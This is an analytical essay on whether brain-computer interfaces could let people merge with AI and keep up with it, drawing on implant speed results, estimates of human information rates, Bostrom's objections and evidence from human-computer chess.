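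Researchers usually measure cursor control in bits per second. If a screen shows 1,024 squares, picking the right one conveys 10 bits, because 2^10 is 1,024. One correct choice a second scores about 10 bits per second, and wrong choices lower the score. The best of three volunteers in a 2017 Stanford study managed 3.7, and Arbaugh's record was 9.51. Tesla North reports that, according to Neuralink, able-bodied people using a mouse typically reach 8 to 10, and several of its participants have exceeded this range. One of them, Nick, passed 10 in his first week.

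The rival company Paradromics advertises a much higher figure, over 200 bits per second, in *Think Fast*. The figure comes from the company's own device benchmark, so it doesn't show that anyone can control a cursor twenty times faster than Arbaugh.

To restore speech, surgeons put electrodes in the part of the motor cortex that moves the lips, tongue and jaw. The decoder works out which sounds a person is trying to make, and a language model helps it choose the likeliest words. The main results so far are:

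| Team | Year | Words per minute | Word errors | Conditions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Stanford | 2023 | 62 | 23.8% | 125,000-word vocabulary |
| UC San Francisco | 2023 | 78 | about 25% | about 1,000-word vocabulary |
| UC Davis | 2026 | 56 on average | under 1% in structured tests | almost two years of home use |
| Neuralink | 2026 | 75 | 5.8% | one participant's first week |

虎嗅网 compares these projects but warns against ranking them, because they used different electrodes, vocabularies and tests. Neuralink's result is also the least documented. IT之家's *马斯克旗下脑机公司Neuralink新突破* (2026) points out that the company released it on 28 October without a full paper or any statement of what kind of speaking task the participant did. A rate for reading prepared sentences aloud could be quite different from a rate for conversation.

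The Davis study is slower but more convincing. Its participant, Casey Harrell, has amyotrophic lateral sclerosis (ALS), a disease that destroys the nerve cells controlling movement. In 2023, his surgeon implanted four arrays that record from 256 electrodes (UC Davis Health, 2026). According to NIH's *Brain-computer device helps man speak* (2026), researchers visited two to four times a week for the first 280 days to set up the system. They then taught his caregivers to do it, and he used it almost daily, for more than 3,800 hours in all.

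Harrell rated 79 percent of his sentences as correct or mostly correct and could fix another 13 percent, which is presumably how Nature Asia arrived at its figure of 92 percent. The gap between these results and the near-perfect score in structured tests shows how much harder it is to decode unscripted speech. Even so, Harrell used the system to talk to friends and family, and he kept a full-time job.

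People who can't speak may also prefer to type. Scientific American's *Brain implant allows people who are paralyzed to type using their thoughts* describes a study in which a participant typed 22 words a minute by trying to move his paralysed fingers as if on a keyboard, with 1.6 percent of the words wrong. This is much slower than the speech systems, but the error rate is low.

### The Grok demonstration

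In late October 2026 Neuralink showed an implant working with Grok, the AI assistant made by one of Musk's companies. The participant, Kenneth, has had ALS for seven years. He imagined saying "Hey Neuralink" followed by a task, and a Grok agent took over the computer and opened YouTube, according to 新智元's *马斯克脑机接口最狠升级！Grok接入大脑，意念可操控AI了* (2026). He also phoned his wife using a synthetic voice. Kenneth could enter text in apps without a keyboard, according to Губайловский's *Компания Илона Маска Neuralink показала управление ИИ-агентом Grok с помощью мысли*.

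A user with a cursor has to direct every small movement and click, perhaps a hundred for one task. Kenneth gave Grok one sentence, and the agent worked out the steps. That saves a paralysed person a great deal of effort, and it required no extra electrodes.

It is also the closest anyone has publicly come to wiring an AI to a brain. The implant decoded a sentence, Grok carried out the instruction, and the result appeared on a screen. Grok received only Kenneth's words and put nothing into his brain. Anyone who can speak could give a computer the same order. Kenneth delegated a task to an AI by an unusually direct route, which is much closer to the partnership Licklider described in 1960 than to a mind and a machine working as one.

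### Writing to the brain

People have long used devices that put signals into the nervous system. Cochlear implants turn sound into electrical pulses on the auditory nerve, and more than a million people have received one. Doctors also treat Parkinson's disease by stimulating areas deep in the brain, which can relieve a tremor but conveys no information to the patient.

Sight is harder. A small current in the visual cortex makes a person see a spot of light, and a pattern of spots can form a crude picture. In 2021 Eduardo Fernández and colleagues reported putting 96 electrodes into the visual cortex of a woman who had been blind for 16 years. Over six months she learned to recognise some letters and the edges of some objects. A more successful trial, published in 2025, used a chip under the retina to help people with macular degeneration read letters again, but the chip worked by stimulating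 surviving cells in the eye.

Neuralink plans a vision implant called Blindsight. *Elon Musk says Neuralink’s brain implants could help people with paralysis* (Priyadarshini, 30 October 2026) describes it as one of Musk's ambitions. Musk has said it would start at a low resolution, like an early video game, and might eventually be better than natural sight.

Writing signals to the brain can also make reading signals from it more useful. In 2021 Sharlene Flesher and colleagues at the University of Pittsburgh gave a paralysed man a sense of touch from a robotic arm that he controlled with his brain. With touch, the median time he took to pick up and move an object fell from about 21 seconds to about 10.

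These devices all deliver simple sensations, which the brain then interprets as it would any others. Delivering an idea is harder, because a person's understanding of, say, a proof is spread across neural connections that differ from one brain to the next. Nobody knows which neurons to stimulate to produce that understanding, so for now the best way to learn a proof is to read it.

### Replacing tissue and uploading

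The nearest thing to replacement hardware is a memory device that Robert Hampson and colleagues tested in 2018 on people with epilepsy. The patients already had electrodes in the hippocampus, which helps form memories. The researchers recorded its activity during successful recall, modeled the pattern, and used the model to stimulate the hippocampus. Performance on memory tests rose by roughly a third. The device boosted a damaged region but didn't replace it.

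Kitamura (2025) argues in *Assessing Human Intelligence Augmentation Strategies Using Brain Machine Interfaces and Brain Organoids* that replacing brain tissue is a poor way to keep pace with AI because the skull limits how much can fit inside. He prefers adding to the brain, either with machines connected through an interface or with organoids, small pieces of brain tissue grown from stem cells, though he thinks large organoids might threaten a person's identity. Whether someone would survive having her brain gradually replaced is a separate question from whether surgeons could do it.

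Uploading is further off. In 2024 scientists published a complete wiring diagram of an adult fruit fly's brain, which has about 140,000 neurons. A human brain has about 86 billion, some 600,000 times as many. A wiring diagram also leaves out much of what a working copy would need, such as how strongly each neuron affects the ones it connects to and how that changes with experience.

### Attempts to avoid surgery

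Few healthy people will want skull surgery just to use a computer slightly faster, so several companies are trying to build brain-computer interfaces that don't require it. Merge Labs, which has the most money, raised about $250 million in January 2026 in a seed round, its first large fundraising. SiliconANGLE's *OpenAI invests in brain-computer interface developer Merge Labs* (2026) lists OpenAI, Bain Capital and the video game entrepreneur Gabe Newell among the investors.

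In *Investing in Merge Labs* (2026), OpenAI justifies its investment by arguing that technology becomes more useful whenever people can express what they want more directly, and that brain interfaces would give anyone a natural way to use AI. It also expects AI to speed up research on these interfaces and interpret weak, noisy brain signals, so it will help Merge Labs build models for this work.

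These would also be good reasons to develop a better keyboard. The announcement does not claim that people need the technology to control AI or to avoid irrelevance. Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, is also a co-founder of Merge Labs, in what OpenAI calls a personal capacity, so the investment is weak evidence that independent experts expect the technology to work.

Merge Labs plans to connect with neurons through "molecules instead of electrodes" and to send and receive information by ultrasound. One press account collected in Hypebeast's *OpenAI Leads $252 Million USD Bet on Sam Atlamn's Merge Labs* describes this as gene therapy combined with ultrasound. If that is right, users would avoid an implant in their brain tissue but might have to let a company alter their brain cells. According to the same page, the firm plans to move from research to products "over decades".

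Ultrasound can already show brain activity indirectly. Active neurons draw more blood, and sound waves scatter off red blood cells, so a scanner can map where the flow has increased. The start-up Aleph argues in *Ultrasound imaging of the brain* (2026) that ultrasound is the way to see thoughts, because thoughts are spread all over the brain and even 1,000 electrodes capture at most 0.001 percent of it. The method has worked well in people with part of the skull removed, but bone distorts and weakens the sound.

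In June 2026 Aleph published what it believes is the most detailed image yet of the blood vessels in a living human brain, taken through an intact skull. It made the image by infusing tiny gas bubbles into the bloodstream for four minutes and tracking their movement. The image doesn't show thoughts, and Aleph still needs to make the method work without the bubbles. Blood flow also lags neural activity by a second or more, which would be a serious handicap for an interface meant to be fast.

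Will Biederman, who developed the chip for Neuralink's first implants, has started another ultrasound company, Bridge Neurotech. It has raised $13.5 million and wants to make a wearable device. Constantin reports that in October 2026 the company was recruiting healthy adults for its first human study, in which participants do simple tasks while the machine measures their brain activity.

In September 2026 Kurzweil became an adviser to Subsense, which is developing charged nanoparticles that a user would inhale through the nose. The particles would enter the brain, and a cap containing magnetic coils would use them to read or stimulate neurons (Oreskovic, 2026, *AI visionary Ray Kurzweil is joining a Silicon Valley startup*). Subsense has raised $27 million and is running experiments on mice. The cap it showed at the announcement was a non-working mock-up.

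MIT Media Lab's *Merging Brain and AI at the Nanoscale* presents a similar hope, that tiny electronic devices could reach the brain without surgery and eventually act as extra, synthetic neurons. None of these methods has yet matched what implants do in people. If one did, the case for premise 4 would be much stronger, because millions of people might accept a nasal spray or a cap.

### Restoring an ability and exceeding it

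Nearly all the evidence comes from people who had lost an ability. A device can transform such a person's life and still leave her less able than a healthy person without one. To support the merger argument, a device would have to let someone do more than she could with a healthy body and an ordinary computer.

Cursor control comes closest. If Neuralink's figures are right, a few paralysed people now select targets on a screen faster than the typical mouse user, which strictly speaking exceeds normal ability. But the margin is small, the comparison is Neuralink's own, and practised mouse users may well be faster. The improvement is also only in pointing at things, and faster input may not make anyone think better.

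Speech implants are still much slower than English conversation, which runs at roughly 150 words a minute. Artificial vision is far worse than natural sight. The memory device improved patients' scores relative to their own baselines, but they had epilepsy, which often damages memory, so the study doesn't show that the device would help someone with a normal hippocampus. No published result shows an implant making a healthy person better at reasoning, planning or judging, and current trials don't test this because they recruit people with serious medical conditions. Contrary Research reports that Neuralink intends to explore voluntary enhancement only after the technology has proved consistently safe in patients.

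### Whether merger could arrive in time

Neuralink's next step is a trial called LINK, which the United States Food and Drug Administration allowed it to start in November 2026. It is the country's first pivotal trial of an implanted brain-computer interface, a late-stage study on which a company bases its application to sell a device. Silverman stresses that permission to run the trial isn't approval of the implant. According to AiSeek's *Neuralink gains FDA approval for first pivotal brain‑computer implant trial* (2026), researchers will follow participants for 24 months.

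If the first of them have surgery early in 2027, their two-year results will come in 2029. The regulator might accept earlier data, but the product would still be a communication aid for severely paralysed people. A device for healthy users would need its own trials and a much better safety record, because a healthy person has more to lose from a brain infection and less to gain from controlling a cursor with an implant. The leaders of the main AI companies predict superintelligence by about 2031.

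Speeds have also improved slowly. The best reported cursor rate rose from 3.7 bits per second in 2017 to a little over 10 in 2026, less than a threefold gain in nine years. In 2024 Musk predicted that Neuralink would beat the record "by orders of magnitude" in coming years. Speech decoding was no faster in 2026 than in 2023, though it had become much more accurate. By comparison, general-purpose chatbots failed most problems in hard school mathematics competitions when Arbaugh had his operation in January 2024, and less than three years later AI was proving long-open theorems.

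Kitamura's model can be used to estimate how long an interface would help a person keep up with AI. He assumes that AI's ability grows exponentially, and that people adopt only as much augmentation as they need to stay competitive. If AI's ability doubles every year and an interface doubles a person's, she keeps up for one extra year. Even a tenfold improvement adds only about 3.3 years, since 2^3.3 is roughly 10. These numbers are only illustrative, because intelligence isn't a single quantity that doubles on schedule. But if AI's growth is anything like exponential, a person would need repeated upgrades to keep up.

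Surgery also spreads slowly. The American regulator approved the first cochlear implant in 1984, and the world total took nearly four decades to reach a million. A small group could merge much sooner than everyone else, but that would defeat Musk's aim of preventing a monopoly on AI.

Forecasts about merging also have a poor record. In a 2007 profile, *The smartest (or the nuttiest) futurist on earth*, O'Keefe reported that Kurzweil expected brain-enhancing robots in the bloodstream, or uploading, within a couple of decades. Nearly two decades later, Kurzweil is advising a company that works on mice. His forecast for human-level AI has held up far better, which is a problem for the merger argument.

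The best answer to all this is that AI will speed up the engineering. In *The Gentle Singularity*, Altman imagines a major scientific breakthrough one year leading to true high-bandwidth interfaces the next. AI has already made decoders much better, and it could help design electrodes, molecules and experiments. It can't so easily shorten a trial meant to find out what two years with an implant does to a brain, although governments could decide to accept more risk.

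The order of events is also a problem. If people need superintelligence to design the interface, superintelligence will exist before anyone has merged with it, and people would have to keep control in the meantime by some other method. If that method worked, they would no longer need merger to solve the control problem.

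## Whether a faster connection to the brain would help

Even if a safe, fast interface arrived in time, it would help people keep up with AI, as premise 5 requires, only if a slow connection is what holds them back. Musk thinks it is. In Dubai in 2017, he compared a computer's trillion bits per second with a person's 10. The human figure was for typing on a phone, according to IBTimes UK's *Elon Musk says humans need to merge with machines*. His main concern was "particularly output", as Fortune (2017) quoted him, meaning getting information out of the brain.

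In 2024 Musk told the Lex Fridman Podcast that a person averages less than one bit per second over a whole day. 每经网's *下一个10年押注人类带宽 马斯克布局生物增强* (2026) reports that in a September 2026 interview he put the human peak at about 100 bits per second. That peak is compatible with the much lower daily average, since people spend much of the day asleep or silent. In the same interview he claimed that any technology that speeds up human communication would improve the alignment between people and machines.

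### What the numbers measure

A bit is the information in the answer to a yes-or-no question when both answers are equally likely. If the 26 letters and the space were all equally likely, each typed character would carry nearly five bits. English text carries less because it is predictable. For example, the letter after a "q" is almost always "u". In 1951 the mathematician Claude Shannon estimated that English carries only about one bit per character.

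Someone who types 40 words a minute produces 40 × 6 = 240 bits a minute, or 4 bits per second, assuming about six characters a word, including the space, and one bit per character. Speech at 150 words a minute comes to 900 bits a minute, or 15 per second. Musk's figure for typing is therefore, if anything, too high, and a slow typist can nearly quadruple her output by dictating.

Some estimates for speech are higher. *Where Should Language Sit in a Multimodal Model?* (Xie and Alanwar, 2026) cites a study of 17 languages that found that speech conveys about 39 bits per second in all of them, because faster languages carry less information per syllable. The study estimated the information in each syllable using only the syllable before it as context. A listener who has followed the whole conversation can predict more, so she learns less from each syllable.

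The trillion bits per second, by contrast, is the capacity of a link, which counts every bit the link could carry, however predictable. Computers usually store an English letter in eight bits, so the same typed sentence would count for eight times as many bits on this measure. The gap is still enormous, because at a trillion bits per second one machine could send another about 250,000 novels every second. But people have far less than that to tell an AI, so a link that fast would be almost entirely unused.

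Musk and his critics largely agree on how slowly people communicate, but they disagree about the cause. An implant could make communication much faster if the mind works much faster than the fingers and mouth, but it would help little if the mind itself is slow to make choices.

### The estimate of 10 bits per second

The neuroscientists Zheng and Meister (2024), in *The Unbearable Slowness of Being*, tried to measure how fast people do anything at all. They counted only differences that matter to the task. A typist who hits a key harder, or yawns, hasn't conveyed anything more. An expert who types 120 words a minute, at five characters a word, produces 10 bits per second. They made similar calculations for other activities:

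| Activity | Bits per second |
|---|---|
| Memorising binary digits (world record) | 4.9 |
| Playing Tetris at a high rank | about 7 |
| Expert typing | 10 |
| Playing the strategy game StarCraft professionally | 10 |
| Inspecting a Rubik's cube before solving it blindfolded | 11.8 |
| Memorising a shuffled deck of cards | 17.7 |
| Reading English | 28–45 |
| Recognising objects | 30–50 |

"About 10" bits per second is a loose summary of rates that differ by a factor of ten, but that difference matters little when the rates are compared with what the senses take in. One of the eye's colour-sensitive cells can transmit about 270 bits per second, and the six million in each eye can together transmit about 1.6 billion. People therefore act on roughly one bit in every 100 million.

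Solving a Rubik's cube blindfolded is the most useful case for judging Musk's argument, because the player looks first and moves afterwards. A cube has about 2^65 possible arrangements, so learning which one you are holding takes 65 bits. One champion inspected his cube for 5.5 seconds, a rate of 11.8 bits per second, then put on a blindfold and solved it in about 7.5 seconds. Blindfold solvers tend to spend about as long inspecting the cube as turning it. If slow hands were the main obstacle, inspection should be far quicker than turning. Inspection also includes planning and memorising, but an implant that read the player's motor cortex wouldn't do that work for him.

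Nobody knows why such a large brain produces so little output. This seems to be partly because people follow one line of thought at a time. Even chess grandmasters consider possible moves one after another, although a player who could examine them all at once would have a huge advantage. Meister told Scientific American that the discrepancy would be smaller if people had a thousand parallel thoughts, each at 10 bits per second.

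Zheng and Meister use the term "the Musk illusion" for the belief that the mind holds far more than it can express. A person could do any of about a thousand things in the next second, so she feels as if her mind contains all of them, though she will do only one. They predict that Musk's brain would communicate with a computer through an implant at about 10 bits per second, and suggest that he could therefore use a telephone instead.

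This prediction is testable. In 2024 Musk expected implants to reach 100 bits per second, then a thousand, and perhaps a megabit within five years. Implants that control a cursor have so far reached a little over 10 bits per second. That rate fits Zheng and Meister's limit, but it could also mean that the devices have too few electrodes to keep up with a faster mind. If a user chose among unfamiliar targets at 100 bits per second, the limit would be wrong, at least for that task. If rates stopped rising as companies added electrodes, the hardware would be a less plausible explanation.

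### Objections to the estimate

In an interview with Zimmer (2024) for the New York Times, the neuroscientist Britton Sauerbrei objected that Zheng and Meister left out the unconscious signals people use to stand, walk and recover from a stumble, and that including them would give a far higher rate. Sauerbrei and a colleague later published the objection. Xie and Alanwar accept it and use the figure of 10 bits per second only for language, reading and deliberate choice. But Sauerbrei found the case for conscious tasks "pretty airtight", and the merger argument is about those tasks. Sending a computer the signals that keep people upright wouldn't help them reason faster.

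In *The Speed of Human Thought, and Its Implications for Brain-Computer Interfaces*, Matt Angle of Paradromics, who has a commercial interest in fast implants, estimates how much data it takes to describe the body's changing posture. He takes 14 groups of joints, allows each only ten positions, and updates them ten times a second, which gives 14 × log₂10 × 10, or about 465 bits per second. This doesn't measure how much the person decides. Joints also tend to move together, so the true figure for independent movements is lower.

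Angle is more persuasive about why a slow mind might still need a fast device. A speed camera needs a sharp picture to read the few characters on a number plate, and an implant may likewise have to record a great deal of brain activity to work out one simple choice. He also imagines a game in which a player throws a basketball at the left hoop when a screen shows a cat and at the right hoop when it shows a dog. Each decision is only one bit, and a robot could make the throw from that, but the player would miss out on playing. These are good reasons to build better implants for people who have lost their sight or movement, but they don't suggest that an implant would help a healthy person make decisions faster.

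Jiang (2026), in *More Electrodes, Faster Minds?*, identifies a more serious gap in the evidence. All the measurements come from people using their natural bodies, so they can't rule out a faster stream of plans or meanings that never reaches the muscles. Whether such a stream exists is an open question. Xie and Alanwar point out that people with severe aphasia, who have lost most of their language, can still do arithmetic and reason about other people's minds. Some thought therefore happens without words, though this doesn't show that such thought is any faster.

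Even if there is a faster stream, Jiang doubts that reading it would speed up communication proportionally. A good enough implant might detect a word the user was about to say, another she was reading, and a third she had decided to keep to herself. Only she can decide which to send, and that takes time. Prediction software can reduce the number of choices, as a phone does when it completes a word. The user then produces more words per minute, but the extra words add little information by Shannon's measure because the software could already predict them.

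Bits are also a poor measure of how much a message achieves. A barman who knows his customer can fill an order from "The usual, please", which contains very little information. Jiang points out that short sentences do a lot when both sides share a background. This weakens Musk's claim about alignment, since an AI that knew its user well would need fewer bits from her. Faster communication could still help her correct its mistakes sooner. But it can't convey people's answers to many of the hardest questions about what they want from AI, because they haven't made up their minds.

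### Bostrom's case against implants

In the second chapter of *Superintelligence* (2014), Bostrom considers brain-computer interfaces as one route to superhuman intelligence and expects little from them. He first notes that implant surgery can cause infection, bleeding and cognitive decline. In one study he cites, Parkinson's patients with implants deep in the brain did worse than a comparison group on verbal fluency, attention and verbal memory. These risks are harder to justify for healthy people, who have less to gain.

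This part of his case is the most likely to become outdated. Neuralink's threads go into the outer layer of the brain, so the Parkinson's results may not apply to them. Several companies also hope to avoid surgery altogether.

Bostrom also argues that people already have an excellent connection to computers. The retina sends the brain nearly 10 million bits per second, and a large area of cortex specialises in interpreting them. A screen and a keyboard can give a healthy person most of what an implant could, more cheaply and safely.

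Nobody reads at 10 million bits per second, though. The eye sees letters sharply only near the centre of its gaze, so it takes in text a few words at a time. An implant could in principle deliver a whole paragraph at once. Bostrom's third reason is that more data would hardly speed up thinking unless the brain also got better at making sense of it, which involves nearly the whole brain. People would therefore need a "whole brain prosthesis", which he considers another name for human-level AI. Anyone who could build one would not need to implant it.

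The third reason is the strongest, because it would still apply if surgery became perfectly safe. It is slightly overstated, since a device might improve one ability, such as recall, without replacing everything else. It also concerns input, whereas Musk was mainly worried about output. The argument against him on output depends on Zheng and Meister's evidence that people decide slowly.

### How much stays inside the head

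A calculation by the machine-learning researcher Neil Lawrence seems at first to support Musk, because it suggests that people communicate very slowly for how much their brains compute. In *Living Together*, Lawrence (2017) divides the rate at which a system can compute by the rate at which it can communicate, and calls the result its embodiment factor. He puts a desktop computer at 10 billion operations per second and its connection at a billion bits per second, so its factor is 10. Simulating a human brain might take 10^18 operations per second, and a person communicates at 100 bits per second at most, which gives a factor of 10^16.

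Musk could argue that if the brain computes far more than it can express, a faster connection might let it express some of the rest.

But much of the brain's computation goes into seeing, moving and keeping the body alive. Those results are of no use to anybody else, and most of what the brain computes isn't a conclusion waiting to be communicated. The figure of 10^18 is also an estimate of the computation needed to simulate a brain, which may be much more than the useful work a brain does. Simulating a pocket calculator atom by atom would need an enormous computer, but the calculator would still display only the answer to one sum.

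Lawrence emphasises how well people communicate with little bandwidth. In a scene he borrows from the playwright Beau Willimon, a man whose partner's mother is seriously ill comes home to find his partner sitting in silence, and goes to the kitchen to make her favourite hot drink. When she hears the kettle boil she bursts into tears, because she realises he knows what has happened. They exchange almost no information, but each understands the other in detail. Lawrence thinks limited bandwidth may have helped shape human intelligence, and that a being able to share all its thoughts would arguably no longer be distinct from those it shared them with.

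A faster connection would help people who have lost the ability to speak far more than people who can already talk. On his website, Lawrence (2026) puts ordinary human communication at 2,000 bits a minute and Jean-Dominique Bauby's at 6. A stroke left Bauby almost completely paralysed, and he dictated a memoir by blinking one eye as an assistant recited the alphabet. An implant that restored normal communication would have made him more than 300 times faster.

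### A worked example

Suppose a manager takes 10 minutes to choose between two suppliers. She spends 2 minutes reading an AI's report and typing her reply, and the other 8 thinking. An interface ten times as fast would cut the 2 minutes to 0.2, so the decision would take 8.2 minutes. Even an instant interface would leave the 8 minutes of thinking. Speeding up one part of a job can't save more time than that part used to take, a limit computer engineers call Amdahl's law.

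Even 8.2 minutes is optimistic, because people spend much of their reading time understanding the text. Zheng and Meister's range for reading is 28 to 45 bits per second. Putting the report into her brain faster wouldn't make her understand it ten times as fast.

A faster interface helps a lot when communication takes up most of the time. If a paralysed man needs 1 minute to think of a reply and 9 to enter it, an interface that makes entry ten times faster cuts the total from 10 minutes to 1.9.

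The share of time spent communicating also grows as AI takes over more of the thinking, so Musk is right that slow communication becomes a bigger obstacle. Suppose the manager lets AI do seven of her eight minutes of thinking. The decision now takes 3 minutes, and communication accounts for two thirds of that. A tenfold faster interface would reduce the total to 1.2 minutes. But delegating saved her 7 minutes without the faster interface, which would save at most another 1.8.

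### More than a faster keyboard

So far, this section has considered an interface as a quicker way to exchange messages. Musk's side has a better argument, that a link might change how the brain thinks. tsvibt's speculative blog post *Prosthetic connectivity* develops this possibility in the most detail. tsvibt mostly doesn't see how faster output could make anyone much more intelligent, so the post focuses little on output and proposes connecting the brain to itself. Electrodes would detect when neurons fire in one region, and other electrodes would then stimulate neurons elsewhere in the brain.

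More than half of the cerebrum, the largest part of the brain, consists of long-distance wiring. The fibres that carry signals quickly are thick, so the skull has room for a limited number of them. If artificial wires took up less space, they could join regions that are poorly connected for lack of room. A person might, for example, route signals from the areas she uses for planning into her visual cortex and learn to see patterns in her own thinking.

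Adding connections between parts of a person's own brain avoids Bostrom's objection about the box on the desk, because the brain itself would do the extra thinking. But the brain's two halves already share more than 200 million fibres, so a noticeable improvement might take millions of new connections, and each electrode could damage the tissue around it. The brain may already have all the connections it can use. tsvibt suggests that a few tens of thousands might be enough to link regions that have almost no connection now. That is more practical, but nobody knows whether such links would help. The neurons would still fire no faster, so even a cleverer human would fall behind if AI kept improving.

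Genetic Literacy Project's *Brain-computer interface* (2023) concludes that more bandwidth could matter for linking two people's brains, rather than for faster speech. Vikash Gilja of the University of California, San Diego, believes Musk imagines sending a mental picture from one person's brain to another's.

Words convey some kinds of content badly. Describing a face, for example, can make a witness worse at recognising it. In a replication by 22 laboratories, which Xie and Alanwar report, describing a face after a 20-minute delay reduced correct identifications by 16 percentage points. Sending the mental picture directly would give the police a much better record of it, but mental pictures contain less detail than they seem to, and brains have no common format for them. Bostrom objects to the idea of "downloading" from one brain to another because each brain represents concepts in its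 own way, according to the reading guide *SRG 4*. Two linked people might learn to interpret each other's signals, but only gradually, as people learn a language.

People don't lack memory storage. Zheng and Meister calculate that someone who absorbed 10 bits per second, day and night, for 100 years would take in less than 4 gigabytes, which fits on a cheap memory stick. But a memory stick can't remind her of something she didn't know to look up. A doctor who sees an odd rash may suddenly remember a patient from ten years ago. A device that did this for her would have to track what she was looking at and identify which old case was relevant. That would be very useful, but an AI connected to a camera and an earpiece could do it too, and the reminder would be only a few words long.

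Adding processing power brings the bottleneck back. If an outside processor reasons quickly and sends its conclusions to the brain, the person can take them in only as fast as she can understand them. If the processor acts without waiting for her, the combined system is faster, but the speed comes from the machine rather than the connection, and she has no part in most of the system's decisions.

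## Whether a merged human would keep up and keep control

Even with a very fast connection, a merged system that waits for the person's brain will finish after an AI with no human part. It can be as fast as any rival only if it acts without waiting, and then the person doesn't control what it does.

The blogger niplav argues in *Brain-Computer Interfaces and AI Alignment* that when a person and an AI work together, whichever is worse at a task limits what the pair can do. Once the AI is better, the limit is the person, partly because her brain is slow and partly because somebody has to translate the AI's increasingly unfamiliar ideas into human ones.

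Suppose a machine takes a thousandth of a second to do a step that takes a person one second. If the person handles one step in ten, the merged system takes about a hundred times as long as the machine alone. For the system to take only twice as long, she could handle only one step in a thousand.

One step in a thousand could still matter a great deal if it were the right one. The dilemma therefore allows for a person who intervenes rarely, where she can add the most. Chess players have tried this for two decades and recorded the results.

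### Human-computer chess

In freestyle chess, players may use any help they like, and they call a team of humans and computers a centaur. Eight large freestyle tournaments took place between 2005 and 2008. Centaurs consistently came first, according to *Modeling the Centaur* (Shoresh and Loewenstein, 2025), although chess programs were by then stronger than any human.

The humans in a winning human-computer team didn't have to be good at chess. ChessBase's *Dark horse ZackS wins Freestyle Chess Tournament* (2005) describes how two American amateurs with three computers and four chess programs won the June 2005 event. In the final they beat a Russian grandmaster, who also had computers and a strong colleague. People suspected Garry Kasparov of secretly helping the amateurs, which he denied.

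It is less clear that centaurs played better moves than programs. In *Freestyle Chess Versus Computers Alone*, the computer scientist Kenneth Regan used a later program to grade about 850 freestyle performances and a similar number by computers alone. Of the 100 performances that agreed most often with the later program's choices, 85 were freestyle. But the centaurs' average error was slightly larger. Many of the computers had more time per move, which may explain part of the difference.

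By 2014 the centaurs' lead was small. *The Freestyle Battle 2014* (Nickel, 2014) reports that after 18 of 29 rounds they led unaided programs by 53.5 points to 42.5. But they had played White, which has the advantage of moving first, in 54 of those 96 games. They scored about 65 percent with White and 44 percent with Black, so with equal colours they would have scored roughly 54 percent.

Nickel, who directed the tournament, thought that humans helped by choosing openings and comparing programs that disagreed. They also lost time operating the machines and made mistakes. A human on the team is not much of a safeguard if he defers to the machine. In one game between two centaurs, Black had a winning queen check, but he trusted several programs that rated the position a draw and played something else. His opponent had seen the winning move on his own screen.

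Three years later the lead had nearly disappeared. A participant's table in TalkChess' *IC Ultimate Challenge Tour 2017*, a forum thread about a $20,000 event, puts two programs and three centaurs within 13 rating points near the top. With a 13-point gap, the stronger side can expect to score about 52 percent. The table is rough because the tournament's records sometimes misreported who had played as a centaur. In TalkChess' *$20,000 ICUC*, another participant warned that with so many draws, mouse slips would decide the results.

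In December 2017 DeepMind announced AlphaZero, a program that learned chess in under a day by playing against itself, then beat a champion program. The economist Tyler Cowen had promoted centaurs, teams of a human and a chess program, as a model for the future of work. After AlphaZero, Marginal Revolution's *The Age of the Centaur is Over* (2017), published on the blog Cowen shares with Alex Tabarrok, declared that the human now added "absolutely nothing". Humans briefly seemed to have a role again when programs began to differ more in style, because somebody had to decide which one to follow. According to Marginal Revolution's *“Centaur chess” is now run by computers* (2024), a program now makes that choice too.

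Shoresh and Loewenstein's experiment helps explain why it is so hard to step in only rarely. They built a team from two chess programs. Maia had learned to imitate strong amateur players, and Leela had taught itself. When the two disagreed, a third program, the manager, picked one of their moves. At first the partners were about equally strong, with Maia alone scoring 40 percent against a common opponent and Leela 35 percent. A manager that had learned from experience which partner to trust raised the score to 54 percent. A chess engine doing the same job reached only 50 percent, though at full strength it would have scored 94 percent by playing its own moves.

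The researchers then replaced Leela with stronger versions. Both managers could still make the team better than Leela alone after the first improvement, but neither could after the next two. Maia's moves could still help, though. The researchers also tested an "oracle" that could simulate how both partners and the opponent would respond. It chose Maia's moves sparingly, and the team did considerably better than Leela alone. No real manager has that foresight. A person merged with a much stronger AI might similarly have a few valuable corrections to make and no way of knowing when to make them.

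### What correspondence chess shows now

In correspondence chess, players have days to think about a move and may use any program, so human slowness does not put the team at a disadvantage. Jon Edwards, who won the 32nd world championship in correspondence chess, denied that he simply had the best computers and described his winning ideas as "computer checked but human inspired and directed" (Edwards, 2023, *USA’s Jon Edwards Wins the ICCF World Championship*).

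He was gloomier in *Artificial intelligence and correspondence chess* (Edwards, 2023), where he credited his title partly to luck, including a win from a clerical error. He thought people might still contribute very long plans. In one game he manoeuvred for 37 moves to make his opponent advance a single pawn. The next stage would have taken more than 50 moves without a capture or a pawn move, which the rules treat as a draw, so he tried something else, and the game was drawn.

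According to CCLA, an American correspondence chess league, draws rose from 75 percent of games in the 25th world final to 93 percent in the 30th. In the 33rd, which ended in August 2025, 126 of the 136 games were draws. Tani (2025), in *Report of the Title Tournament Commissioner*, explains that the other ten were in effect wins by default, because one player, a former champion, had died. Ten people shared the title. A year later, 54 percent of the games in the 34th final had finished, all in draws, according to the next *Report of the Title Tournament Commissioner* (Tani, 2026).

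These results suggest that unlimited time keeps people from doing harm but doesn't make them useful again. They don't prove that the humans contribute nothing. Every competitor has a computer, so there is no program playing alone for comparison, and if perfect play leads to a draw, a slightly better team has no way to show it.

### Whether other work is like chess

*Gwern about centaurs* (avturchin, 2018) reposts a comment by the writer Gwern Branwen. Gwern argued that the centaur era lasted barely a decade in chess and a year at best in the board game Go, so people should expect to become a liability in other kinds of work too. A reader objected that one can't generalise from games with limited options and no hidden information. Gwern replied that Cowen and Kasparov had been happy to generalise from chess when the lesson was comforting. That is a fair criticism of Cowen and Kasparov, but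 it doesn't show that other work resembles chess.

The most important difference is that chess players agree on what counts as winning. Suppose a council has to decide whether to close a village school. An AI might forecast pupil numbers, bus fares and exam results far better than any official. The residents could accept all its forecasts and still disagree about how much to pay to keep the village alive. A stronger AI wouldn't settle that disagreement the way a stronger engine settles an argument about a chess move. The residents have a say in the decision because it is their village, and they don't need to forecast better than the AI to keep that say.

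Most jobs involve both forecasts and disputed goals. The pattern in chess is probably a good guide to forecasting in the long run, though experiments with human-AI teams in other fields, covered in a later section, are better evidence about the present. It is a poor guide to disputed goals, but this does little to support merging, because residents can say what they want at a meeting, and brain implants wouldn't make them agree.

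A merged person could leave nearly all the thinking to the AI and still keep control, provided that it did what she wanted. Someone in a taxi likewise does none of the driving but chooses where to go.

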